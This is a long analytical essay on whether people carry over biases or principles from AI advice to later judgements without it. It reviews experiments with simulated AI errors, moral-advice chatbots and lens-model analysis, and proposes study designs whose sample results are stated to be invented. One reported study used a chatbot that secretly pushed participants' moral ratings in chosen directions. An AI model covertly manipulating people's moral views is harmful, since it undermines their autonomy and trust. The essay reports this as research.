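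Some participants then saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI above each sample. The recommendations were correct except for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which the AI always labelled as mostly dark. In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, including ten of this kind. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten, compared with 0.7 for students without it. This shows only that people follow an AI's errors while they can see its advice.

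The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added 25 samples that everyone classified alone. In the third, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, some starting with the AI and others without it. The table shows how often they misclassified the 40/60 samples.

| Group | Errors with the AI | Errors without the AI | Ambiguous samples classified the AI's way, out of five |
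|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI first | 35% | 18% | 2.91 |
| Experiment 2, never had the AI | – | 6%, then 5% | 2.15 |
| Experiment 3, AI first | 37% | 33% | 3.72 |
| Experiment 3, AI second | 37% | 7% | 2.65 |

In the second experiment, people who had used the AI made more than three times as many of these errors as people who never had. In the third, they made almost five times as many as people who had not yet used it. They made few errors on the other samples, so they had not just become careless. Many also knew that the AI was fallible, as 80.7% of participants in the third experiment reported noticing mistakes in its advice.

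The last column is the closest to a transfer test. Its samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the instructions gave no answer, and the AI had never labelled one. But the AI's labels fit the rule that a sample is dark if at least 40% of its cells are dark. Someone who had absorbed that rule would also treat the evenly split samples as dark. People who had used the AI did so more than the others, by 0.37 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.61 in the third.

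Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had relied on the AI may have needed time to start examining the samples carefully again, or they may have learned a new criterion from its labels. They point out that slow readjustment should have made the errors decline during the unaided phase, but there was no significant decline in the third experiment, either when the AI was switched off or later. This is rather weak evidence against slow readjustment, since the drop when the AI was switched off came close to significance (*p* = .085) and the error rate fell by about half in the second experiment. The ambiguous samples are better evidence of learning, because someone who had merely stopped looking closely would have no reason to favour the AI's side once its labels were gone.

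The unaided phase directly followed the assisted one, so the experiments don't show that the effect lasts a week. Vicente, Matute and colleagues later found the same pattern in 86 medical students (*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, 2025), again with simulated samples and an unaided phase soon after the assisted one. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the dermatologist Joseph Kvedar called the 2023 design "almost flawless" as psychology but said it had very limited implications for physicians, because it involved neither trained professionals nor approved diagnostic software.

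### Warning people about the AI's mistakes

An obvious precaution is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this in three experiments with the same kind of task. In the first, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest neither figure. In the other two, the warning was that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

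| Experiment | What participants heard | Errors afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 7% |
| | 80% of its advice is correct | 13% |
| | Neither figure | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 13–14% |
| | No warning | 24–31% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 15% |
| | No warning | 24% |
| | General warning, but never used the AI | 6% |

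The table counts errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The second experiment has ranges because the AI missed cases of the disease for some participants and gave false alarms for others.

In all three experiments, people who were warned about the AI's errors made fewer themselves, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the differences in the unaided phase were not significant. In the second, warned participants made significantly fewer errors over both phases combined. In the third, unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning helped, but the difference between warned and unwarned participants (15% errors against 24%) was not significant. While participants were still using the AI, the warning made almost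 no difference in that experiment (32% errors against 35%).

The warnings also didn't detectably stop the bias from spreading to ambiguous samples. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of these the AI's way and unwarned participants 66%, a difference that could easily be chance. An examiner who warns Nadia that the AI might be mistaken therefore still has to test for copied shortcuts. Warnings could also cause too much distrust. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people became less likely to trust a fair model after reading that it might be biased. In a moral lesson, a warning might lead some learners to reject a principle they would otherwise have found convincing.

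### From coloured cells to moral cases

The participants in these experiments knew the correct rule before they used the AI, so they could check every label against the sample, and the researchers could count every departure from the rule as an error. But Nadia learns the rule from the same AI that departs from it. She may find its habit harder to notice because she has no independent standard to check it against, or easier to resist because she already has opinions about secrets and children. We can't tell from the experiments with coloured cells which effect is stronger.

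The fictitious AI also gave no reasons. An AI that discusses moral cases may reveal its habit, for instance by mentioning the children in every explanation, and an attentive learner could object. But the explanations could also make the habit more persuasive. A moral shortcut can also involve any of dozens of facts, while the AI's error with the cells only moved one boundary along one scale.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer, a precaution recommended for moral lessons, may not be enough to prevent copying. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had people judge whether twelve faces, shown for half a second, looked more sad or more happy on average. People gave their own answer, saw the answer of an AI that called about 65% of the sets sad, and could then change theirs. Exactly half the sets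 were sad, and before working with the AI, people called 49.9% of them sad. While they worked with it, their first answers drifted towards its bias, with 56.3% "more sad" overall and 61.4% in the last block. However, people were still using the AI when they gave these answers, and a quick impression of twelve faces is not much like a considered judgement about keeping a confidence.

### Working out which facts drive a verdict

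To find a copied shortcut, an examiner needs to know how much weight the learner gives to each fact. She can estimate this by regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of facts that best predicts a set of answers. She codes each fact as 1 if it is present in a case and 0 if it isn't, then fits an equation such as

log-odds of disclosure = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × harm + *b*₂ × no remedy + *b*₃ × (harm × no remedy) + *b*₄ × children

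Here "harm" means serious harm, "no remedy" means that nothing gentler would work, and each *b* is a weight. Only *b*₁ would be large for Sofia, and only *b*₃, which counts when both conditions hold, would be large for Petra. The model needs one more term for Nadia, because she reacts to children only when the harm is serious. The test must vary the facts independently, with children appearing about equally often in each of the four combinations of the two conditions.

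Each person gives only 24 verdicts, so it is better to estimate the weights for a whole group while allowing individuals to differ. If Petra never departs from the principle, ordinary logistic regression has no finite best estimate for her weights, because larger weights always fit slightly better. The examiner can then use a version that penalises extreme weights, or just report how often Petra discloses in each combination.

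She also needs to know how much weight the AI gives each factor, which she can't reliably infer from the instructions she gave it. She should have the AI judge all the test cases several times, in fresh conversations that learners never see, and run the same regression on its verdicts. A large weight on children would show that the AI has the habit.

A method that grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik compares the two sets of weights. His lens model treats the facts of a case as a lens through which someone judges something she can't observe directly. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, use the example of pathologists who judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. Researchers compared their judgements with how long the patients lived and found practically no correlation.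 To study copying, the examiner can put the AI's verdicts in the place of the survival times. The lens model equation then divides a learner's agreement with the AI into parts:

*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

| Term | Meaning when the AI's verdicts are the standard |
|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Correlation between the learner's verdicts and the AI's |
| *R*ₑ | How well the listed facts predict the AI's verdicts |
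| *R*ₛ | How well the same facts predict the learner's verdicts |
| *G* | Correlation between the two sets of predicted verdicts, which is high if learner and AI weigh the facts alike |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained |

Suppose *R*ₑ is 0.9 and *C* is 0. A learner who shares the AI's priorities but applies them erratically might have *G* = 0.95 and *R*ₛ = 0.6, which gives *r*ₐ = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.51. A learner who steadily applies rather different priorities might have *G* = 0.63 and *R*ₛ = 0.9, which also gives *r*ₐ ≈ 0.51. They agree with the AI equally often, but only the erratic learner seems to have adopted the AI's weights.

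Kaufmann and colleagues leave *C* out of their analysis because it averaged only 0.08 in earlier research. Leaving it out here would be a mistake if the regressions had no term for the combination of harm and remedy. Suppose an AI applies the principle perfectly to equal numbers of cases from all four combinations. Separate weights for harm and remedy would explain only two thirds of the variation in its verdicts, so *R*ₑ would be 0.82. If Petra agreed with the AI on every case, her *R*ₛ would also be 0.82, *G* and *C* would both be 1, and a third of her agreement would come from the part with *C*. Without *C*, the examiner's analysis would miss what she wanted to teach, which is that both conditions must hold at once.

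The equation also leaves out the individual weights, as *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* points out, so a high *G* could hide a difference in the weight given to a single fact, such as the presence of children. It was designed for judgements on a scale. For yes-or-no answers, *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* uses a logistic version that divides the unexplained agreement into three parts. The weights themselves describe a person's answers without showing how she reached them, so Nadia may have cared more about children than about privacy all her life rather than copied that priority from the AI.

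### Planting a different shortcut in each group

An experimenter can rule out that explanation by randomly assigning the shortcut each person is exposed to. The design below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

Two AIs teach the twelve original clinic cases, in which either both conditions hold or neither does. Both state the full principle once, in the same words, and give the same verdict on every case. Only their explanations differ. AI A always stresses the harm and AI B always stresses the alternatives to reporting, though everything they say is true. When they advise the doctor to report the nursery worker with tuberculosis, A says that the children could become gravely ill, and B says that the worker has refused every other way of protecting them. For the patient with a cold, A says that his sister would hardly suffer, and B says that the doctor could ask him to keep his distance.

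About ten days later, the learners judge new cases without AI. The important cases meet only one condition, such as the cook with typhoid whose canteen accepts sick notes, or the cook with a stomach bug whose canteen rejects them. The principle requires silence in all of these. The table shows how often each group discloses.

| Group | Serious harm only | No gentler remedy only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
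| Taught by A, which stresses harm | 60% | 20% | +40 |
| Taught by B, which stresses the lack of alternatives | 25% | 55% | −30 |

Each group discloses in 40% of these cases on average, so a total score would make the groups look identical even though they make mistakes in opposite kinds of cases. Subtracting one difference from the other gives the crossover, 40 − (−30) = 70 percentage points.

People's earlier beliefs can't explain a crossover of this size, because random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of beliefs. Most people may already think that serious harm matters more than the lack of alternatives. If this added 15 points to both groups' figures for serious harm, the differences would become +55 and −15, and the crossover would still be 70. A general tendency to speak up would cancel out in the same way. Beliefs could still change the size of the crossover by affecting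 how readily people accept A's emphasis, but only if the AIs differed in the first place.

Remembering the AI's verdicts can't explain the difference between the groups either. Both groups heard the same verdicts on the same cases, so a learner like Malik, who relies on remembered verdicts, would give the same answers in either group.

Chance could still leave the groups slightly different. If each group has 100 people and the gap between a person's two disclosure rates has a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% interval for the crossover on these particular stories runs from about 59 to 81.

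The crossover also doesn't show which AI changed people more. A may have drawn attention to harm, or B may have distracted people from it. A third group whose AI gives both conditions equal space would serve as a baseline. The experimenter should write the explanations in advance, because a learner who can ask A "what if he agreed to stay at home?" might hear about alternatives after all. Blind raters should check that the two sets are equally long, clear and convincing.

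*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* is a partial precedent. It used simulated AI recommendations that either reinforced or challenged gender stereotypes. The two groups started out alike and then moved in opposite directions, and a replication that aimed for 96 people per group found the same result. But people could still see the recommendations when they made these judgements. Lyu and colleagues also compared two morally programmed chatbots, whereas A and B teach one principle and differ only in what they emphasise.

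### When a copied shortcut is good enough

Copying an AI is sometimes reasonable. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning even an AI's bias can be perfectly rational for someone who thinks the AI judges better than people do. They also found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI. A shortcut can also be easier to apply than a principle. Suppose a nurse works where nothing gentler would help in 95 of every 100 cases of serious harm. The shortcut "disclose if the harm is serious" would then lead to the same decision as the full principle in those 95 cases, and a tired nurse might not do much better with the full principle. But in a school where staff can usually talk to the family first, the same shortcut would expose many people's secrets unnecessarily.

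Whether a shortcut is acceptable therefore depends on where the learner will use it, how much harm its mistakes do and whether she knows when to stop relying on it. An unnecessary disclosure is especially bad because nobody can take it back. Shortcuts are also riskier if many people learn from the same AI. A nurse who is unsure about a case can normally ask a colleague, but if both have copied the same shortcut, the colleague is likely to repeat the mistake and make her more confident in it.

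A departure from the written principle isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Some people would defend Nadia's view that children in serious danger come first. If she had thought it through, it would be odd to say she had merely copied it.

### Copying or considered agreement

Someone who copied the AI's priorities and someone who considered them and agreed may give identical verdicts. Answers given before the lesson help a little, since a learner who already favoured disclosure in such cases didn't get that view from the AI. For other learners, the examiner has to see how they respond to a consideration that the AI played down.

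She could show A's learners the cook with typhoid again and ask whether it matters that the canteen accepts sick notes. Some may change their verdict immediately, which would suggest they absorbed A's emphasis without thinking about alternatives. Another learner may answer that customers have a right to know who has been handling their food, whether or not the cook stays at home. A never gave that reason, so this learner has probably done some thinking of her own.

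The examiner could also tell a random half of the learners that chance decided which condition their AI would stress, and simply ask the other half to reconsider. If disclosure in the cases with only serious harm fell from 60% to 35% among those who were told, but only to 57% among the others, many people had apparently been relying on the AI's authority. But some of the drop might be overcorrection, as with the warnings about bias. A learner who doesn't change her mind may have good reasons, or may not want to admit that she was influenced.

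Another case can help separate these possibilities. If the learner says that customers have a right to know who handled their food, the examiner can describe a cook who fell ill on holiday and will stay at home until he has recovered. He hasn't handled anyone's food, so her reason doesn't support telling the canteen about his illness. If she would still tell the canteen, that reason probably wasn't what led to her verdict.

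## What existing experiments on AI moral advice show about transfer

Research on AI moral advice began by testing whether people follow it at all, which is a simpler question than transfer. In 2023 Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice that ChatGPT had written beforehand about the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several others. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that readers shifted their judgements towards the advice. Because they judged the same dilemma that the advice was about, the experiment could not show how they would judge a different one.

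Six studies from 2025 and 2026 went further. Lyu and colleagues retested people two weeks after they talked to a chatbot, as did Teng and colleagues in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Landes, Francis and Everett varied the reasons an AI gave. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of an AI with that of a unanimous group of people. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT argued against each person's own judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), military cadets received advice from a robot or a human they had worked with for three months.

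To provide good evidence of transfer, a study should test people without the AI, on new cases, after a delay and against a suitable comparison group.

| Study | AI absent at the test? | New cases? | Delay? | Comparison group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, Study 1 | Yes | No, the same 20 dilemmas | Two weeks | People who talked to a different chatbot |
| Lyu and colleagues, Study 2 | Yes | Yes, 11 policy proposals | No | People who had no chatbot |
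| Teng and colleagues | Yes | No, the same eight scenarios | Two weeks | The same people's ratings of scenarios they had not discussed |
| Landes and colleagues, Study 3 | No | No | No | People who saw other versions of the advice |
| Venerina and colleagues | No | No, the AI answered each dilemma first | No | People who judged alone |
| Tamura and colleagues | No | No | No | None |
| *Robots in the moral loop* | No | No | No | People with a human adviser |

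None of the six experiments tested people on new cases, without the AI, after a delay. The two studies by Lyu and colleagues come closest. One retested people on the same cases after a delay, and the other used new cases but had no delay.

### The same dilemmas two weeks later

Lyu and colleagues built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that defended moral rules and one that favoured whatever would produce the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed each with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The researchers used process dissociation to separate aversion to causing harm (*D*) from concern for outcomes (*U*). The table gives the average scores, some of which are negative because the researchers rescaled them.

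| Score | Chatbot | Before | Just after each discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| *D* | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| *U* | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| *U* | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principle and left the other roughly unchanged. After two weeks, people kept 72% of the gain in *D* and 81% of the gain in *U*, and the groups differed by 0.53 standard deviations on *D* and 0.73 on *U*. This is good evidence that the conversations had a lasting influence. The study had no group without an AI, but both groups judged the same dilemmas three times, so repetition can't easily explain why their scores changed in different ways.

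Lyu and colleagues say the persistence suggests "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". They are right that people judging alone two weeks later had little reason to humour a chatbot. But the participants could have internalised 20 verdicts without internalising a principle. They had exchanged an average of about 49 messages with the chatbot and made a final decision on every dilemma, so they could have remembered both its opinions and their own answers. Lyu and colleagues expected the two-week gap to limit the role of memory, and it probably did, but even a small amount of memory could produce the same pattern.

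Suppose that, before talking to a chatbot, Malik rejects the harmful act in seven of the ten congruent dilemmas, where it would do little good, and in four of the ten incongruent ones, where it would have the best outcome. Afterward, he remembers only two of the chatbot's verdicts that differ from his own, one on each kind of dilemma. If the chatbot was rule-based, it opposed the act in both. If it was utilitarian, it opposed the act in the congruent dilemma and supported it in the incongruent one.

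| What Malik remembers | Rejects, congruent | Rejects, incongruent | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Two verdicts from the rule-based chatbot | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Two verdicts from the utilitarian chatbot | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Remembering two verdicts is enough to raise only *D* in one case and almost only *U* in the other. Someone who had learned the chatbot's principle would show the same pattern, so when the dilemmas are the same, the scores can't be used to determine whether participants remembered the verdicts or learned the principle.

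Lyu and colleagues also suggest that the effect on *U* may last longer than the effect on *D*, because only *D* fell significantly over the two weeks. But the falls, 0.23 and 0.16, are too similar to support much of a contrast.

### From dilemmas to public policy

In the second study by Lyu and colleagues, 274 Americans judged the 20 dilemmas either alone or with one of the two chatbots. They then rated 11 policies that they imagined their local government was considering, such as mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and a ban on private gun ownership. The chatbots had not discussed these policies. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the transfer was far in knowledge domain but near in temporal context, because everything happened in one session.

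The rule-based chatbot raised *D*, and through *D* it had a significant negative indirect effect on people's intention to vote for each of the 11 policies and on their agreement with ten of them. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect through *U* on any policy.

An indirect effect is the product of two numbers. The first is how much the chatbot changed people's *D* scores, which averaged 0.45 with the rule-based chatbot and −0.18 without one, a difference of 0.63. The second is how much agreement with a policy differs per point of *D*, holding group and *U* constant. For a policy guaranteeing free choice on abortion, the indirect effect was −0.52 on a seven-point scale, so each extra point of *D* was associated with about 0.8 points less agreement.

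Random assignment supports the first number but not the second. For example, people who are very averse to harm in dilemmas may also be more religious and oppose abortion for that reason. The product would then be negative even if talking to the chatbot had changed nobody's view of abortion. The transfer effect would be the plain difference in policy ratings between the group that used the chatbot and the group that didn't. The main text doesn't report that difference and refers readers to a supplement for the full analysis.

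The policies are also a poor test of either principle. A utilitarian deciding whether to ban private guns first has to estimate how many lives a ban would save. Lyu and colleagues give a similar reason why the utilitarian chatbot had no consistent effect, which is that people who care equally about outcomes can disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be. The rule-based principle doesn't give a clear answer either, because a person could cite one rule in favour of compulsory vaccination and another against it.

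Lyu and colleagues predicted that the rule-based chatbot would make people less willing to support new policies, because supporting one is an act for which they might feel responsible. The results fit this prediction, but all 11 policies were proposals for change, and the chatbot had spent the session arguing against harmful acts. Its users may just have become more inclined to say no. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking some people about allowing torture and others about banning it. Someone who had learned a rule against harming people should oppose allowing it and support banning it, while someone who was merely wary of action would be reluctant to support either.

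At most, the study suggests that reluctance to approve of something carried over from one task to another within about an hour. I would not call this far transfer of a principle, even if the groups' policy ratings did differ.

### A chatbot that argued in both directions

Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong asked 53 people to rate how immoral eight events were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Each person discussed four of the events with a chatbot, for five minutes per event. For the other four, they chatted about harmless topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Without telling people what it was doing, the chatbot tried to make them more lenient about events they had rated above 5 and stricter about events they had rated below 5.

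Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. The chatbot had also pushed 26 of these people to be stricter about at least one event, and their ratings of those events rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but neither change between the end of the conversation and the follow-up was statistically significant.

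The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own. Someone who rates an event 8 may have been in a severe mood that day, and is more likely to give it a 7 than a 9 the next time. The control ratings started at about 5.5 on average, so upward and downward drift among them would largely cancel out. The paper's main index of persuasion has the same problem. It counts a fall from 8 to 7 as +0.125 if the chatbot discussed the event, because the chatbot was aiming for a lower rating, but as −0.125 if the event was a control.

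Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing high ratings of discussed events with high control ratings, and low ratings with low control ratings. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings of discussed events had changed, which is fair evidence of an immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not. The researchers see this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it may also mean that the control ratings were falling later towards the level the discussed ratings had already reached. The most useful comparison would be the total change from the first rating to the last in each set. The paper doesn't report this for the matched sets, so the size of the lasting effect is uncertain.

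Participants also rated how much punishment each person in the scenarios deserved, which the chatbot had not been told to influence. These ratings provide a modest test of whether changing a verdict affects a related judgement about the same case. Overall, punishment ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first (*p* = .026), but the difference from the control events had disappeared two weeks later (*p* = .62). When the chatbot argued for strictness, punishment ratings were significantly higher only at the follow-up. When it argued for leniency, they never changed significantly.

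People may have adjusted one number without thinking very differently about the event. But someone can decide that favouring a relative is worse than she thought and still not want the manager punished, so the result is only weak evidence against deeper learning.

This chatbot taught no single principle, so testing people on new scenarios would not have solved the main problem. It could make a person stricter about one event by stressing foreseeable harm, then make the same person more lenient about the next by stressing the pressure on the wrongdoer. A learner might remember to look for both factors, but no verdict on a ninth event would count as applying what the chatbot taught.

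### Deferring to the AI or weighing its reasons

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas to try to separate deference to an AI from persuasion by its reasons. People defer when they change their minds because the AI recommended something, and they are persuaded when they consider its reasons themselves and find them good. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300.

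In their third study, 663 people in the UK first answered a dilemma on a slider from −50, the selfish option, to 50, the altruistic one. After trying a chatbot on other problems, they saw the dilemma again with a recommendation to be selfish. For some, the recommendation was followed by ordinary reasons, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education. Others got a neutral summary of the dilemma instead, and the rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

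In the first two groups together, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, and the two groups did not differ significantly. People who got no reasons moved 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while people who got absurd reasons moved 6.9 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about this result. They conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, unless something in it is obviously wrong.

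That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out some benefit from good reasons. If the first two groups were about the same size, the averages imply a shift of roughly ten points with reasons and seven without, and the researchers did not show that these shifts were equivalent. Their good reasons may not have been very good. In their first study, which used the same AI-written advice, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. Strong reasons for a more attractive conclusion might have made more difference.

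Trust in the adviser doesn't seem to explain the deference. In the first study, advice attributed to a human philosopher was no more persuasive than the same advice attributed to ChatGPT, although people rated the human as more reliable. In the second, the chatbot first gave some people useless answers to other questions. They trusted it less, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the other participants.

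People who deferred to the AI should respond differently to new cases than people who were persuaded by its reasons. Suppose that a week later, the participants read about a woman who has promised to sell her bicycle to her nephew for $80 before someone else offers her $120. Someone who deferred may remember that the AI favoured the higher price and recommend it again. In a second version, the nephew has already turned down another bicycle and needs this one to get to a new job. One of the AI's reasons in the laptop case was that the uncle would understand. A person who took that reason seriously should see that it is much weaker here, but someone who remembers only the recommendation may miss this.

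If everyone deferred to the advice, people who got reasons should be no more likely than people who got none to change their answer between the two versions. If they learned from the reasons, they should be more likely to change it. Both groups changed their minds by similar amounts on the first day, but this doesn't rule out learning, because an explanation may start to help only when the problem changes, as in Judd's dart experiment.

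Someone who defers could still learn a rule after hearing enough verdicts, as some of the lung-scan trainees may have done, but one recommendation about a laptop is not enough to learn a rule from.

### When reasons did make a difference

Landes and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Krügel and colleagues found that a short justification did not make ChatGPT's advice on a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive. Venerina and colleagues found that adding moral reasoning did make advice more persuasive. Their participants heard a robotic voice answer each of 18 dilemmas before they answered themselves. They thought the voice was an AI, but a researcher was secretly playing recordings. In 12 of the dilemmas, the voice's answer went against common opinion. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, people who heard only the answers averaged 1.56, and people who also heard a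 sentence or two of moral reasoning averaged 1.23. A third group, who heard six actors agree on the same answers, averaged 1.12.

The two results may be compatible. Advice to take the higher price for a laptop isn't shocking, so readers may accept it without reasons. An unpopular answer to a life-and-death dilemma can look like a malfunction, and in interviews, several people who had heard only the answers said the AI must be poorly trained. Reasons may matter most when they show that a strange answer is not just a mistake. However, the index is hard to interpret because Venerina and colleagues treat closeness to its reference answers as conformity to the AI, even though they derived those answers from people who judged alone, and the AI was meant to contradict those people.

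Venerina and colleagues also asked participants to write down their answers privately. People who had heard the actors wrote something different from what they had said aloud 56% of the time, compared with 2.6% for people who had heard the AI's reasoning. The researchers infer that reasons from an AI may have a lasting effect on attitudes. The comparison suggests that the AI group felt less social pressure, but they wrote their answers moments after hearing the AI, so the experiment can't show how long any change lasted.

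### Changing one's mind on the spot

Tamura and colleagues asked 130 people in Japan about two trolley dilemmas, one about pulling a switch and one about pushing a man off a footbridge. They then played each person a recording of ChatGPT arguing against their answer, and asked again. This time, 32% reversed their judgement on the switch and 37% on the footbridge. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, but trust in AI made no detectable difference. The study had no control group that answered twice without hearing an argument, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway.

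The researchers could have tested near transfer with a small change to the procedure. After playing the argument about the switch, they could have asked about the footbridge again before playing the footbridge argument. If someone's view of the footbridge had already changed, the first argument would have carried over to a case it did not mention. They would also have needed a group that heard no argument, to rule out changes caused only by answering again.

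In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months before receiving its moral advice, so those months don't count as a delay between the advice and the test. The cadets chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser then urged them to minimise total deaths, and 30 changed their answers. When it urged them to protect civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answers. The robot and the human had similar effects.

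The first piece of advice may have made little lasting impression, or the second may have been persuasive too. Everyone received the advice in the same order, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper concludes that such advice helps shape future judgements, but the only later judgement it measured came straight after new advice. If Ines asked a second chatbot about the carbon monoxide alarm, her next judgement would also come straight after new advice.

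### Adding the missing test

Researchers could answer much of the question by extending the first study by Lyu and colleagues. They would add a group that never talks to a chatbot, and present new dilemmas in the final session before repeating the 20 old ones. Some of the new dilemmas should be ordinary ones in which the harmful option requires an act. In others, following the rule should require an act, and doing nothing should break it. For instance, a man has promised to return a borrowed van today, but a charity that is using it would do more good by keeping it another week. The table shows what each explanation predicts for people who talked to the rule-based chatbot, compared with the group that never talked to one.

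| What people learned | Old dilemmas | New dilemmas, rule forbids an act | New dilemmas, rule requires an act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's verdicts | Closer to the rule | No clear change, unless a case resembles an old one | No clear change, unless a case resembles an old one |
| The shortcut "if in doubt, do nothing" | Closer to the rule | Closer to the rule | Further from the rule |
| The principle | Closer to the rule | Closer to the rule | Closer to the rule |

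The old dilemmas give the same result in every row. The ordinary new dilemmas would distinguish remembering verdicts from using the shortcut or the principle, and dilemmas like the one about the van would distinguish the shortcut from the principle.
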